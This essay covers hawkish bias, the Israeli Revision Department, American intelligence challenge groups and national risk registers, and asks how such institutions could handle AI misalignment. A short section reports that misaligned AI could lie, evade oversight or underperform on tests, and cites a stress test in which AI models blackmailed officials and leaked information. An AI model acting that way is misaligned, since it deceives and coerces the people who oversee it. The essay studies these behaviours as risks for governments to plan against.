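# Devil's advocates and national risk registers as checks on hawkish bias, and their use for AI misalignment

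## Hawkish bias and the two remedies

Hawkish bias is a systematic tendency to overestimate an opponent's hostility, or the value of confronting them, relative to the evidence. Psychologists and political scientists use the idea to explain why leaders in a dispute listen more readily to advisers who favour force than to those who favour talks. Critics of security institutions often also complain that armies, intelligence agencies and ministries watch their rivals closely but neglect dangers that don't come from an enemy, such as floods and pandemics.

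Two kinds of institution are relevant to these complaints. A challenge unit is an office that an agency pays to argue against the agency's prevailing view; the Revision Department of Israeli military intelligence is a well-known example. A national risk register is a government's list of serious dangers. Some governments, including Britain's, use it to score accidents and natural hazards on the same scales as attacks. The record of both institutions matters for a newer danger, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not do what people intend, because that danger too can arise without anyone meaning harm.

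### Why hawks persuade

*Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 *Foreign Policy* article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, then a doctoral student in government, lists the biases that psychologists had documented over forty years. Kahneman and Renshon were surprised to find that every one favoured hawks. By their definition, hawks favour coercion, are more willing to use force and doubt the value of concessions, while doves doubt the usefulness of force and look for political settlements. They claimed that a leader who hears a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more convincing than the arguments warrant, not that hawks are usually wrong.

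One source of the hawk's advantage is the *fundamental attribution error*, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and discounting their situation. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009), a longer chapter on the same idea, cites a classic experiment by the psychologists Jones and Harris. Participants read short essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some were told that the writers had chosen their side, others that the writers had had no choice. Both groups inferred the writer's real opinion from the essay, with only a small difference between them. Governments can make the same error when they interpret another country's military actions. In October 1950, as United Nations forces drove north through Korea, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, felt sure that China's leaders could not doubt the forces' peaceful intentions towards them. China had warned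 that it would intervene. When it did, Washington took the intervention as a sign of fundamental hostility, though some historians now believe that the Chinese leaders saw the advancing army as a threat to their regime.

*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Some wariness of an adversary's offers is sensible, but in this experiment only the attribution changed.

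Once a war has begun, an *aversion to sure losses* helps keep it going. Kahneman and Renshon offer a choice between losing $890 for certain and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses $900 on average, $10 more than the sure loss, yet a large majority choose to gamble. A leader who is losing a war faces a similar choice, because withdrawing means accepting a certain loss now, while fighting on keeps open a small chance of avoiding it.

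The 2009 chapter adds a mechanism that bears directly on how states plan for danger. *Pseudo-certainty* is the tendency, in a problem with two stages, to treat what is certain in the second stage as if it were certain outright. Israel's debate in the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt is the example. The risk that Israel would lose a war was the product of two probabilities:

P(war) × P(losing, if there is war)

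Holding the Sinai plainly reduced Israel's chance of losing if war came, and Israeli hawks focused on that. Returning it might reduce the chance of war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the return doubled the chance of losing a war from 10 to 20 per cent but cut the chance of war from 50 to 10 per cent. The overall risk of fighting and losing a war would fall from 5 per cent to 2. An adviser who considers only what happens if war comes will wrongly conclude that the return increases the risk, and this advice will sound prudent.

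### A benchmark for bias

A hawkish judgement is not by itself evidence of bias, because the rival may really be hostile. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that British doves misjudged Hitler before the Second World War, and that a state may sensibly demand much better than even odds before it trusts a dangerous adversary's promise. A bias is an error that is more likely in one direction than in the other, so a researcher needs many judgements and some standard of the right answer to find one. In their 2009 chapter, they admit that nobody can prove bias in a single decision. Their standard is the view of an imagined observer who is well informed and uninvolved. This standard is subjective, since a hawk and a dove will imagine different observers.

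Doves may also be biased. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), a post on an international law blog, summarises a reply by the conservative journalist Matthew Continetti, who argued that hawks take an adversary's hostility at face value and doves do the same with its docility. The experiments in the 2009 chapter lend this some support. They show that people attribute the good deeds of those they like to character, and the good deeds of those they dislike to circumstance. The direction of the error therefore depends on people's initial attitude. States already in dispute usually distrust each other, so the error favours hawks, but it can favour doves when a leader has decided to trust another government. Kahneman and Renshon end the chapter by saying that they have found no deep reason for the pattern, which they call "intriguing".

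Statements that anyone can check provide a firmer benchmark. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time. Friedman also put some questions in mirror-image pairs. Half the respondents might be asked for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 pairs the mean total was 110 per cent, and the total exceeded 100 per cent in 244 of them.

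Officials, then, lean towards believing whatever hypothesis they are asked to judge. Friedman suggests that this may contribute to threat inflation. The bias applies as much to "the rival will back down" as to "the rival will attack", so it makes officials more hawkish only where they mostly hear hypotheses of the second kind. That seems likely in a security agency, but the survey did not test it. The answers were also quick intuitions. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found that the forecasts were underconfident, so the habits of a working office may cancel the bias or even reverse it.

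A brief intervention can correct part of the problem. Friedman gave a random subset of officials two minutes of reading about the errors of earlier respondents. Their average Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. Even the officials who did the reading did worse on average than someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question, who would have scored 0.250.

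Psychology may not be the main cause of exaggerated threats. *Alarums and Excursions*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that has long argued for American restraint abroad, argues that the United States is strong enough to pursue wide aims overseas and that its leaders inflate dangers to win support for them. In a formal model of elections and conflict by Siddhartha Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, the electoral process favours hawks when voters know neither a politician's ideology nor their ability, according to the press summary *Global conflicts inflamed by election-seeking 'hawkish' politicians, study finds* (2022). The cause matters for any remedy because a good counter-argument can correct an honest mistake but will do much less about a minister who gains from the exaggeration.

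Officials also have reason to lean towards alarm because they are usually blamed more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) points out that large inquiries followed Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the many exaggerated warnings of the same decades rarely drew comparable scrutiny. As the security news site OODA Loop (2004) explained, policy makers are relieved if a danger turns out smaller than forecast, and nobody can accuse the analyst of having missed it if it turns out real. When an overrated rival never attacks, there is also no disaster to investigate, and officials can credit their own vigilance. False warnings do sometimes lead to inquiries. The search for Iraq's missing weapons led to one that, as RAND remarked, was perhaps the first in history on that scale. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence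 Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe the result as "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame the agencies for a missed attack, the agencies lower their threshold for warnings, critics then blame them for a false alarm, and the threshold goes back up. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other without making the agency any better at telling a real danger from an apparent one.

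### Two errors under one name

All of these mechanisms need an opponent. The attribution error needs someone whose conduct calls for explanation, and reactive devaluation needs someone who makes an offer, so neither explains why a state would leave a flood defence unrepaired. Yet complaints about hawkish institutions regularly conflate overrating an adversary with neglecting dangers that have no adversary. The two errors may reinforce each other, since money spent on countering a rival is not available for the flood defence. But a government can make either error without the other, for example by judging its rivals soberly while having no plan for an epidemic.

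Challenge units address the overrating of adversaries by building the case against an existing assessment. Ordinary discussion is a poor substitute, since groups in experiments have shown hawkish biases about as strongly as individuals. Because a devil's advocate needs an assessment to contradict, the unit cannot raise a danger that no analyst has written about unless its charter lets it choose its own subjects.

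Risk registers address the neglect of dangers that have no adversary. Assessors must give each entry a likelihood and an impact, whether or not anyone intends the harm, so a flood and a bomb are rated on the same scales. A register does little to make the entry on the bomb accurate, because if the experts overrate the attacker, the register will include their inflated estimate. But having to write down a separate likelihood may make it harder for assessors to forget the first factor in the Sinai calculation.

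Israel set up the Revision Department to guard against complacency after the surprise attack of October 1973, which its intelligence officers had thought improbable. British officials drew up their register to plan for civil emergencies. Neither device was meant to make states less hawkish. A contrarian office argues against whatever view prevails, so it will counter an alarmed consensus but will also argue for alarm when the consensus is calm.

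### Threats, hazards and loss of control

Emergency planners divide dangers by intent. A *threat* is a danger from someone who intends harm, such as a terrorist or a hostile state. A *hazard* is a danger that no one intends, such as a flood, a pandemic, or an accident at a chemical works.

AI is hard to fit into this division. *Misalignment* means that an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the upper chamber of the British parliament, described the routes to loss of control in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. Control can lapse passively when people stop overseeing a system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust automated answers too much, or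 because competitors have automated and they feel they must too. A system can also actively undermine control. This can happen because someone designed it to resist interference, perhaps to do harm, or because it is misaligned. For instance, developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system pursues something they did not want. The Library cites a stress test set in an imaginary company, in which AI models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information.

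The passive route is a hazard, like a slow industrial accident. A system that somebody built to do harm is a threat, and a security service can look for the builder. A misaligned system is awkward to classify. No person wants the harm, so it is by definition a hazard, but the system may lie, evade oversight or underperform on tests to hide what it can do. Planners for this hazard therefore cannot rely on their measurements the way flood planners can.

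Intelligence officers know about concealment, but much of their other training is useless against a misaligned AI system. They ask who the enemy is, what he wants and what would deter him. A misaligned system has no capital city to spy on and no leader to threaten, and its developer may be a law-abiding domestic company. Officers are also constantly tempted to ask a more familiar question instead, such as which rival state will get the technology first.

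Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, came close to naming the difficulty in his annual threat update in October 2025. "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm", he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He added that MI5 and its partners were working on the problem.

### Bureaucratic standing

An assurance in a speech commits nobody to very much. A problem has *bureaucratic standing* when the machinery of government must go on dealing with it after the speech is over and the minister has changed. That takes four things, and the way to find out whether a problem has them is to ask:

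1. Who owns it? Some named department or official has to answer for assessing the danger and preparing for it.
2. What is the budget? The owner needs money and staff for this danger, beyond a share of some general fund.
3. Who has access? People with bad news, or an unpopular argument, need a way to put it before those who decide without a superior's stopping it on the way.
4. Who must reply? Someone has to be under an obligation to accept the warning and act, or to reject it and give reasons.

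An owner, a budget, access and a right to an answer can each exist without the others. An owner with no budget is responsible for the danger but can't pay to reduce it. A unit with access to the prime minister but no right to an answer can send memoranda for years and have them all ignored. The same four questions apply to an Israeli colonel's dissenting paper, a British influenza plan and an American AI institute. In principle, a register supplies the owner and a challenge unit supplies the access, but neither brings a budget for the danger itself or obliges anyone to reply unless somebody writes that into its rules.

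## Israel's devil's-advocate office, from 1974 to 7 October 2023 and after

In the autumn of 1973, the research department of AMAN, the Israeli army's Military Intelligence Directorate, was the only body that assessed intelligence for the whole government. Its officers thought Egypt and Syria were very unlikely to go to war. Both countries attacked on 6 October, the fast of Yom Kippur.

The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the chief justice, blamed the mistake largely on a fixed belief known as "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not start a war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Anyone who accepted both claims could conclude that neither front was in danger as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft for such strikes.

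Many warnings reached AMAN in the days before the war, but its analysts found harmless explanations for them. They reasoned that the Syrian army was deploying for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had done before. AMAN's director, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, had promised the army enough notice of any all-out war to call up its reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. The day before the attack, AMAN still rated the chance of war as "low", or even "lower than low". Zeira gave his warning at about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October. He expected the attack at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

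### Where the office came from

The commission recommended that Zeira, his deputy for research and the army's chief of staff lose their posts. It also objected to AMAN's monopoly, since ministers had received a single assessment and had nothing to compare it with. Jonathan Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists four remedies that the commission proposed:

- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the army
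- a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry
- an analysis unit in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service
- a narrower role for AMAN, which would study military questions only.

The commission wanted several agencies to compete. Its list of recommendations does not include the separate idea of an office inside AMAN that argues against AMAN.

AMAN probably devised the office itself, under pressure from the commission's criticism, though the commission may have suggested it somewhere in its three reports. Popular accounts often credit the commission. *The Oversight Body That Could Prevent the Next Massacre*, by the Israeli politician Idan Roll, states that the commission recommended an independent department for devil's-advocate assessments. But according to a news report from the time, JTA's *Zeevi to Be Intelligence Advisor*, the secretary of Yitzhak Rabin's cabinet told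 reporters what had become of each of the commission's recommendations and did not mention an office for dissent. He listed the adviser, the Foreign Ministry's new research centre, the Mossad's new unit and some unspecified changes to the structure of military intelligence. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* also describes the commission's remedy as stronger analysis in the other agencies.

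The distinction matters because the commission's remedies would have reduced AMAN's power, which an internal critic did not do. Most of the remedies did not last. Jonathan Roll attributes this partly to AMAN's resistance and partly to cabinet politics, since Rabin's senior colleagues did not want a prime minister with more authority over intelligence. Yosef Kuperwasser, who headed AMAN's research division until 2006, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the agencies made it known they would paralyse and isolate any adviser, and that prime ministers did not want a go-between either. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry did get their analysts, but AMAN remained the only agency able to put together a full national picture.

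The same war led American intelligence officials to attempt a devil's-advocacy programme of their own, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft*.

The office is small and permanent, and its officers decide for themselves when to disagree. Outside Israel, many people know it only through the legend of the "tenth man". In the film *World War Z*, a Mossad agent says Israel was ready for a plague of zombies because, whenever nine of ten advisers dismiss a large danger, the tenth must argue that it is real. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew history of the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, relates this rule to a maxim of the American investor John Templeton, who advised building a bridge the way ten engineers recommend but not buying a share that ten analysts call cheap. Newspapers have reported the rule as fact. In *How Israeli Intelligence Failures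 Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, a 2017 article for the *Toronto Star*, Kaplan called it a key idea of the post-war inquiry.

### How the Revision Department works

The fullest academic account in English is Eyal Pascovich's *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* (2018), published in *Intelligence and National Security*. The office, which he calls the Revision Department, had two officers and a 1975 mandate to prevent another failure of warning. The officers could choose their own subjects, read the raw intelligence and send their papers to national leaders. From 1983 the department reported directly to AMAN's director, so the research chief, whose work it criticised, had no authority over it.

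These are unusual powers for two officers, but none of them obliges an analyst or a minister to explain why he rejected a paper.

The department must first identify an assessment to challenge, which can be hard. Analysts often write without committing themselves, or run several arguments together, as Kobi Michael notes in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of *The Devil's Advocate* published by INSS, a Tel Aviv research institute. The department's officers usually comment on the assessment or write a short note. On rare occasions they issue a formal paper titled *Ipcha Mistabra*, "the contrary is probable", which sets out a full opposing case with evidence, as an ordinary research paper would. The head of the department need not believe the case. If AMAN's senior officers find it plausible, they have reason to think something is wrong with the official view.

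Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who became head of the department in November 1999, favoured what he called a deductive method. He started from a hypothesis, such as a weapon that an enemy would want and could get, rather than from reports, as analysts normally do. He then searched the existing reports for traces of it and kept the hypothesis until something refuted it. The method can catch a danger that few reports mention, but Kashi found that colleagues could easily dismiss a hypothesis for lack of evidence.

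Accounts differ on how AMAN received the department's work. Kuperwasser, whose division was its main target, wrote that the analysts respected its officers and seriously considered their conclusions. Sternberg and colleagues report that many people doubt its value, including heads of the research bodies. According to INSS, its officers damage the working relations they depend on when they try to shake other people's certainty. An office that criticizes too often may be left out of the everyday discussions where analysts form their views. The department's influence has therefore risen and fallen with how much AMAN's director trusted its head. One director, Tamir Hayman, made the department a civilian body. Attempts to set up similar offices in the Mossad and in the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, failed, as did an attempt to set up one for all the agencies together.

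Kuperwasser also says that any analyst in AMAN may write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his own department, and that senior officers do not hold it against him. Analysts seldom write these memos. Kuperwasser says this is because the official assessment usually includes their views already, but junior officers may also doubt that dissent is good for their careers.

The department's mandate directs its officers to look for missed dangers rather than exaggerated ones. Kuperwasser says they also write papers on sudden changes for the worse, even when the defence establishment thinks such changes unlikely. Pascovich found three successes on the public record, and only one involved arguing that an enemy was less dangerous than AMAN believed.

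### Lebanon: the dissent that was less alarmed

In the late 1990s Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon as a buffer against Hizballah, the Shia movement that Iran and Syria supported. In February 1997 a helicopter disaster killed 73 soldiers on their way to posts in the strip, and an ambush that September killed 12 more. AMAN's analysts nevertheless advised against leaving without Syria's agreement. They expected that if Israel did, Hizballah would extend its attacks into Israel and kill more Israelis than it was already killing.

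The Revision Department issued a formal contrary paper on 27 March 1998. Three of its former officers, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, describe the dispute in a chapter of *The Devil's Advocate* and warn that they give only their own side. Colonel Even, then head of the department, wrote that a withdrawal would greatly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. He reasoned that Hizballah, Syria and Lebanon had all wanted Israel out for years, and that large attacks across the border might bring the Israeli army back. He also thought that Hizballah's supporters in the south hoped to rebuild after a long war. He expected Syria to avoid sponsoring attacks inside Israel, because Israel could retaliate on Syrian soil and Syria hoped to lose its reputation in Washington as a supporter of terrorism.

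AMAN's leaders discussed Even's papers in a series of meetings and rejected his case. His successor, Kashi, continued the argument in several papers in 2000. One of these, written in mid-May, received no recorded response. By then the research division had written its own paper challenging the assessment, with a similar conclusion. The division's leaders had discussed that paper too and left the assessment unchanged.

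The dissenters were better received in the office of Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999. His aides passed on the department's arguments, which the three officers believe helped him in his discussions. Barak hardly needed persuading, however, because he had already told the army's chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without a Syrian agreement.

Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Hizballah concentrated most of its operations on a small disputed area. It still abducted soldiers there that October, and another abduction in July 2006 led to a war. Even's forecast was right for the few years it covered.

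It is less clear that his reasons were right. Even's assumption was that Hizballah wanted Israel to leave and would protect its victory. Kashi believed that Hizballah wanted Israel to stay, because without an occupier to resist it would lose its claim to be Lebanon's defender. Both views lead to the forecast of a quieter border, so the calm that followed cannot show which was correct.

### The missile: a warning without a reply

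In April 2003 Kashi lectured on his deductive method to a course for naval intelligence officers, who asked for an example. They chose the question of whether Hizballah had any weapon designed for use against Israeli ships. The accepted answer was that it had none and could only fire artillery in the general direction of the sea.

Kashi first asked the class whether Iran had anything suitable to supply. Iran made missiles for firing at ships from the coast. Kashi then asked whether Iran would refuse if Hizballah requested some, which seemed unlikely because Iran had already supplied rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. The class laughed when Kashi asked whether Hizballah might turn the missiles down if Iran offered them. Kashi concluded that Israel had either failed to collect the evidence or had the evidence and had not understood it.

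Kashi went back to his office and searched the files. Several reports pointed to such missiles, and some indicated the C-802 model. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers and copied AMAN's research offices. Nobody answered. He put the matter in a file of unsolved problems and reviewed it every month, but he found nothing new and did not write to the navy again.

On 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hizballah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hizballah could threaten Israel's ships. Most said no. One lieutenant colonel disagreed, but had only a gut feeling to go on. That evening a missile hit the warship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of its crew. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence had ruled out such a weapon, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber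 security*.

Kashi learned only after the four deaths that naval researchers had drafted a reply to him in July 2003 and never sent it. They wrote that they already knew of the reports, and that Iran would not give such an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation. Had they sent the reply, Kashi could have disputed that assumption three years before the attack. He learned only by chance of the army's inquiry into the attack, where naval officers blamed a lack of intelligence warnings. He asked to speak and told the meeting about his letter, and the chief of staff had the intelligence part of the inquiry redone.

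The Leiden article counts this case among those in which the devil's advocate had an impact. That is generous. The department took a more alarmed view than the official one, but Even and colleagues concede that it changed neither the navy's assessment nor its preparations.

The remaining success that Pascovich cites was also an alarming prediction. Before the Palestinian parliamentary election of January 2006, the department argued that Hamas, the Islamist movement, would win, although its rival Fatah was generally expected to. Hamas won a majority of the seats. The warning had no visible effect on policy, as Israel let the vote go ahead.

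### How much the successes prove

Three known successes in four decades are weak evidence of the department's accuracy, because its papers are secret and nobody outside AMAN can count its failures. Suppose the department wrote a hundred papers contradicting the official view, and the official view was wrong in ten of those cases. The department would have ten successes even if its officers had chosen which views to challenge at random.

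For a minister with a contrary paper on his desk, the useful question is how far it should change his mind. That depends on whether the department objects more often when AMAN is wrong than when AMAN is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the official view is wrong, given that the department has objected, is:

P(wrong | objection) = P(objection | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(objection)

If AMAN were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and the department objected to 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and 30 per cent of the right ones, it would object in 33 per cent of all cases (6 per cent in which AMAN was wrong and 27 per cent in which it was right). Given an objection, the chance that AMAN was wrong would be 6 ÷ 33, or about 18 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. The official view would still probably be right, but 18 per cent may be more than enough to justify a minor precaution, such as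 switching on a ship's defences. If the department objected to right and wrong assessments equally often, an objection would leave the chance at 10 per cent and the minister could ignore it. The published record does not show how often the department objects to right or wrong assessments.

The department's former officers think this is the wrong test. They argue that if accuracy were the aim and the department achieved it, AMAN should replace its whole research division with the two critics. They see their job as drawing attention to the exception, and they want AMAN to judge the department by its influence on how analysts and commanders think. They also say the department costs so little that a few correct warnings would justify the expense.

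This argument has some merit, since a contrary paper that is wrong can still be useful if it makes analysts check an assumption. But influence is even harder to measure than accuracy, and the department's best-known successes look worse when judged by it. Brigadier General Yossi Baidatz, a former head of research, used to say that Lebanon was the department's one great success. AMAN's leaders did debate the Lebanon papers, and by May 2000 their assessments showed a trace of the department's thinking, but the leaders kept their main conclusion. The missile letter received no reply.

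Successful dissent can also come from outside the Revision Department. *The Devil's Advocate* describes how AMAN's own nuclear researchers suspected that Syria was building a reactor when the accepted view put the nuclear threat from Syria at close to zero. They met scorn and opposition but turned out to be right. The Revision Department played only a small part. The researchers had a depth of knowledge that two generalists could hardly match, and they could keep looking for evidence until they found it.

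### September 2023

Hamas had ruled Gaza since 2007, and by 2023 AMAN's officers again held a reassuring belief about an enemy. They thought that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet and was deterred by Israel's power to retaliate. Jonathan Roll points out that Israel's political leaders shared this belief and had built their policy towards the Palestinians on it.

The head of the Revision Department challenged this belief four times in a week, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing the television station Channel 12. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September, put his case to AMAN's annual strategic assessment session, also on the 26th, and repeated it on the 27th at a weekly debate in front of AMAN's director, Aharon Haliva. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the situation turning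 against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

The details come from a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had a strong motive to put his warnings on record. If the letter is accurate, he chose his own subject, contradicted the prevailing view on the most important question of the moment, and had his papers distributed widely among military and political decision-makers, as the department's designers intended. The army was still not ready when Hamas invaded southern Israel on 7 October, ten days after his last presentation, and killed about 1,200 people.

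One explanation is that the warning was too general. The officer gave a motive and said "soon", but the published extracts from his letter give no date, place or method. Hamas and Israel had fought many limited conflicts, mostly with rockets and air strikes, so a commander who fully believed the warning might have checked his missile defences and still left the border fence thinly guarded.

Other officers had more specific information. Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit, had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack, and AMAN turned it into an intelligence report in 2022, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Lawfare reports that weeks before the attack Unit 8200 also collected details of how Hamas was training to invade and take up to 250 hostages. A sergeant in the unit, known as V, connected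 the plan with the training. In an email quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, V warned senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas had practised the plan and had forces able to carry it out when the order came.

Accounts differ on how far V's warning travelled. According to Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments*, Haliva, the commander of Unit 8200 and Haliva's head of research all say they never received the document. But another non-commissioned officer claims to have mentioned V's concern to Haliva when he visited the unit three days before the attack.

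Together, the two warnings would have made a good case for reinforcing the border that autumn. V could describe how Hamas would attack, though not when, and the head of the Revision Department had a reason to expect trouble soon, though the extracts don't describe what form it would take. Kashi's search in 2003 shows how a critic can turn a general warning into a specific one. He assumed that the missiles existed and reread the files with that in mind. An analyst who had done the same in September 2023, assuming that Hamas was about to attack and searching AMAN's own files for how it might do so, could have found Jericho Wall.

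A general warning also justifies some precautions on its own. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's Southern Command had complained that Unit 8200 was devoting too little effort to Gaza, and Roll reports that nobody corrected this. Shifting some of the unit's effort to Gaza for a few weeks would have been a small step to take in response to a contrary paper. So although the warning's vagueness helps explain why the army did not expect an invasion on 7 October, it does not explain why the army did so little in the ten days before.

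The advice that reached the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, also left out the dissent. During the night before the attack, officers noticed suspicious activity in Gaza and woke him. He heard that all intelligence officials agreed that Hamas was following its routine and that they expected nothing unusual in the near future, according to Israel Hayom (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the head of the Revision Department had told AMAN's director more or less the opposite. Halevi, who knew Gaza well, was uneasy despite the reassurance. He asked for a call to the head of Southern Command and wrote himself a note, "Do not think this is nothing," while he waited.

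### Inquiries and proposals after the attack

The army published parts of its internal review in early 2025. According to Roll's summary, the reviewers found that AMAN's officers had misread the signs because they believed Hamas was deterred. Information that contradicted this belief was available, even in the last hours, but the officers had not used it to challenge their assumptions. For almost fifty years, AMAN had kept a department to challenge such assumptions, yet Roll's paper on how Israel should organise its warnings of war never discusses it. He concentrates on the question the Agranat Commission raised of whether the army should be the government's main intelligence assessor at all. When he wrote, in June 2025, the government had still not appointed a state commission of inquiry.

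AMAN's director, Haliva, left in August 2024, and Shlomi Binder, the former head of the army's Operations Division, replaced him. According to Ynet's account of a classified inquiry, Binder was never briefed on Jericho Wall in his earlier post. The Revision Department has depended on the goodwill of successive directors since 1983 and still does, though a new director may listen to it more carefully, especially after such a disaster.

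*The Devil's Advocate*, which Sternberg and colleagues published in 2023 with Haliva's support, had already raised the more ambitious possibility of moving the department to the national level and establishing it by law. A law could protect the critics from an unsympathetic director. It could also require AMAN, or a minister, to answer a contrary paper in writing by a set date. Under that requirement, the navy's researchers would have had to send their reply to Kashi.

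Even a duty to reply would have less effect on leaders who had based their policy on the assessment. In 2000 the department's argument suited a prime minister who wanted to leave Lebanon, and his office used it. In 2023 a government that accepted the department's argument would have had to doubt its whole approach to Gaza.

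## American challenge groups: the 1974 proposal, Team B and the CIA Red Cell

American intelligence agencies also misjudged the risk of war in autumn 1973. On 4 October, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked, their joint watch report rated a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely in the near future. On the day of the attack, the CIA argued in its bulletin that a war made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria. William Colby had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, which made him head of the CIA and nominal coordinator of the other agencies. He agreed with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the agencies had failed more at interpreting facts than at collecting them. He wrote to Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus.

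### Colby's challenge mechanism

In January 1974, General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then asked how to make the role permanent. The staff's Product Review Division spent most of the year on that question and finished its proposal in November.

The division relied mainly on interviews with current and former managers of analysis, because no scheme could work without them. An advocate would also be criticising these managers' work, and most of them opposed a standing institution. Some thought the role artificial and argued that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows he is acting a part. Others pointed out that the White House often wanted papers too quickly for anyone to argue the other side. One senior official asked what a policymaker could do,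 apart from worry, with a second position that the agencies had no grounds for believing. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, thought a second position would merely confuse readers.

The managers preferred that analysts and their chiefs question one another's judgements while drafting. But analysts had been free to do that before October 1973. The CIA had also recently abolished its Board of National Estimates, whose members used to criticise each major paper in detail before its release.

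The division listed many possible arrangements. The agencies could call in a single challenger or some consultants for a particular paper, give the job to an existing office, or appoint a panel of three or four eminent outsiders. The largest option was a new office the size of the whole staff of national intelligence officers. The division observed that the options managers would most readily accept were generally the least likely to affect the analysis.

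Richard Shryock, the division's chief, wanted the challenger to try to influence the analysts rather than the policymakers. He thought the right person would not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting, and that a different perspective mattered more than knowledge. Carver replied in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. He had a point, because an advocate who objects to every paper doesn't help readers tell which ones are mistaken.

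In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, plainly controversial or likely to have serious consequences if wrong. Carver's office would decide when to appoint one, so Carver, a leading sceptic of the idea, would have controlled its use. James Marchio, who traced the episode through the declassified files, found no record that Colby decided on the proposal.

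Even the sceptics accepted that a devil's advocate might help where a wrong estimate would do great harm, and one former official said that such cases called for a "worst case analysis". Reserving advocates for these cases is a sensible way to ration effort, but it biases the challenge towards alarm, because an advocate asked only to describe the worst case will seldom tell managers that they have overrated an enemy. The Senior Review Panel, which the CIA created in 1977 to criticise major papers, had a similar bias. Its planners blamed many past failures on analysts who had given too little weight to worst cases.

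Analysts did sometimes present a less alarming view. In 1986, the CIA's head of Near Eastern analysis sent the director a paper arguing that an Iranian victory over Iraq might serve American interests by moderating politics in Tehran and bringing the Gulf monarchies closer to Washington. Most observers at the time thought an Iranian victory would threaten those interests.

### Team B

The idea for the best-known American challenge group came from outside the intelligence agencies. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a panel of prominent citizens, including the nuclear physicist Edward Teller. The board believed that the national estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for the president, had underrated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis" by a separate group.

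Colby resisted the proposal. According to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*, he found it hard to imagine how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community. He suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in preparation. The board did so, found it weak, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

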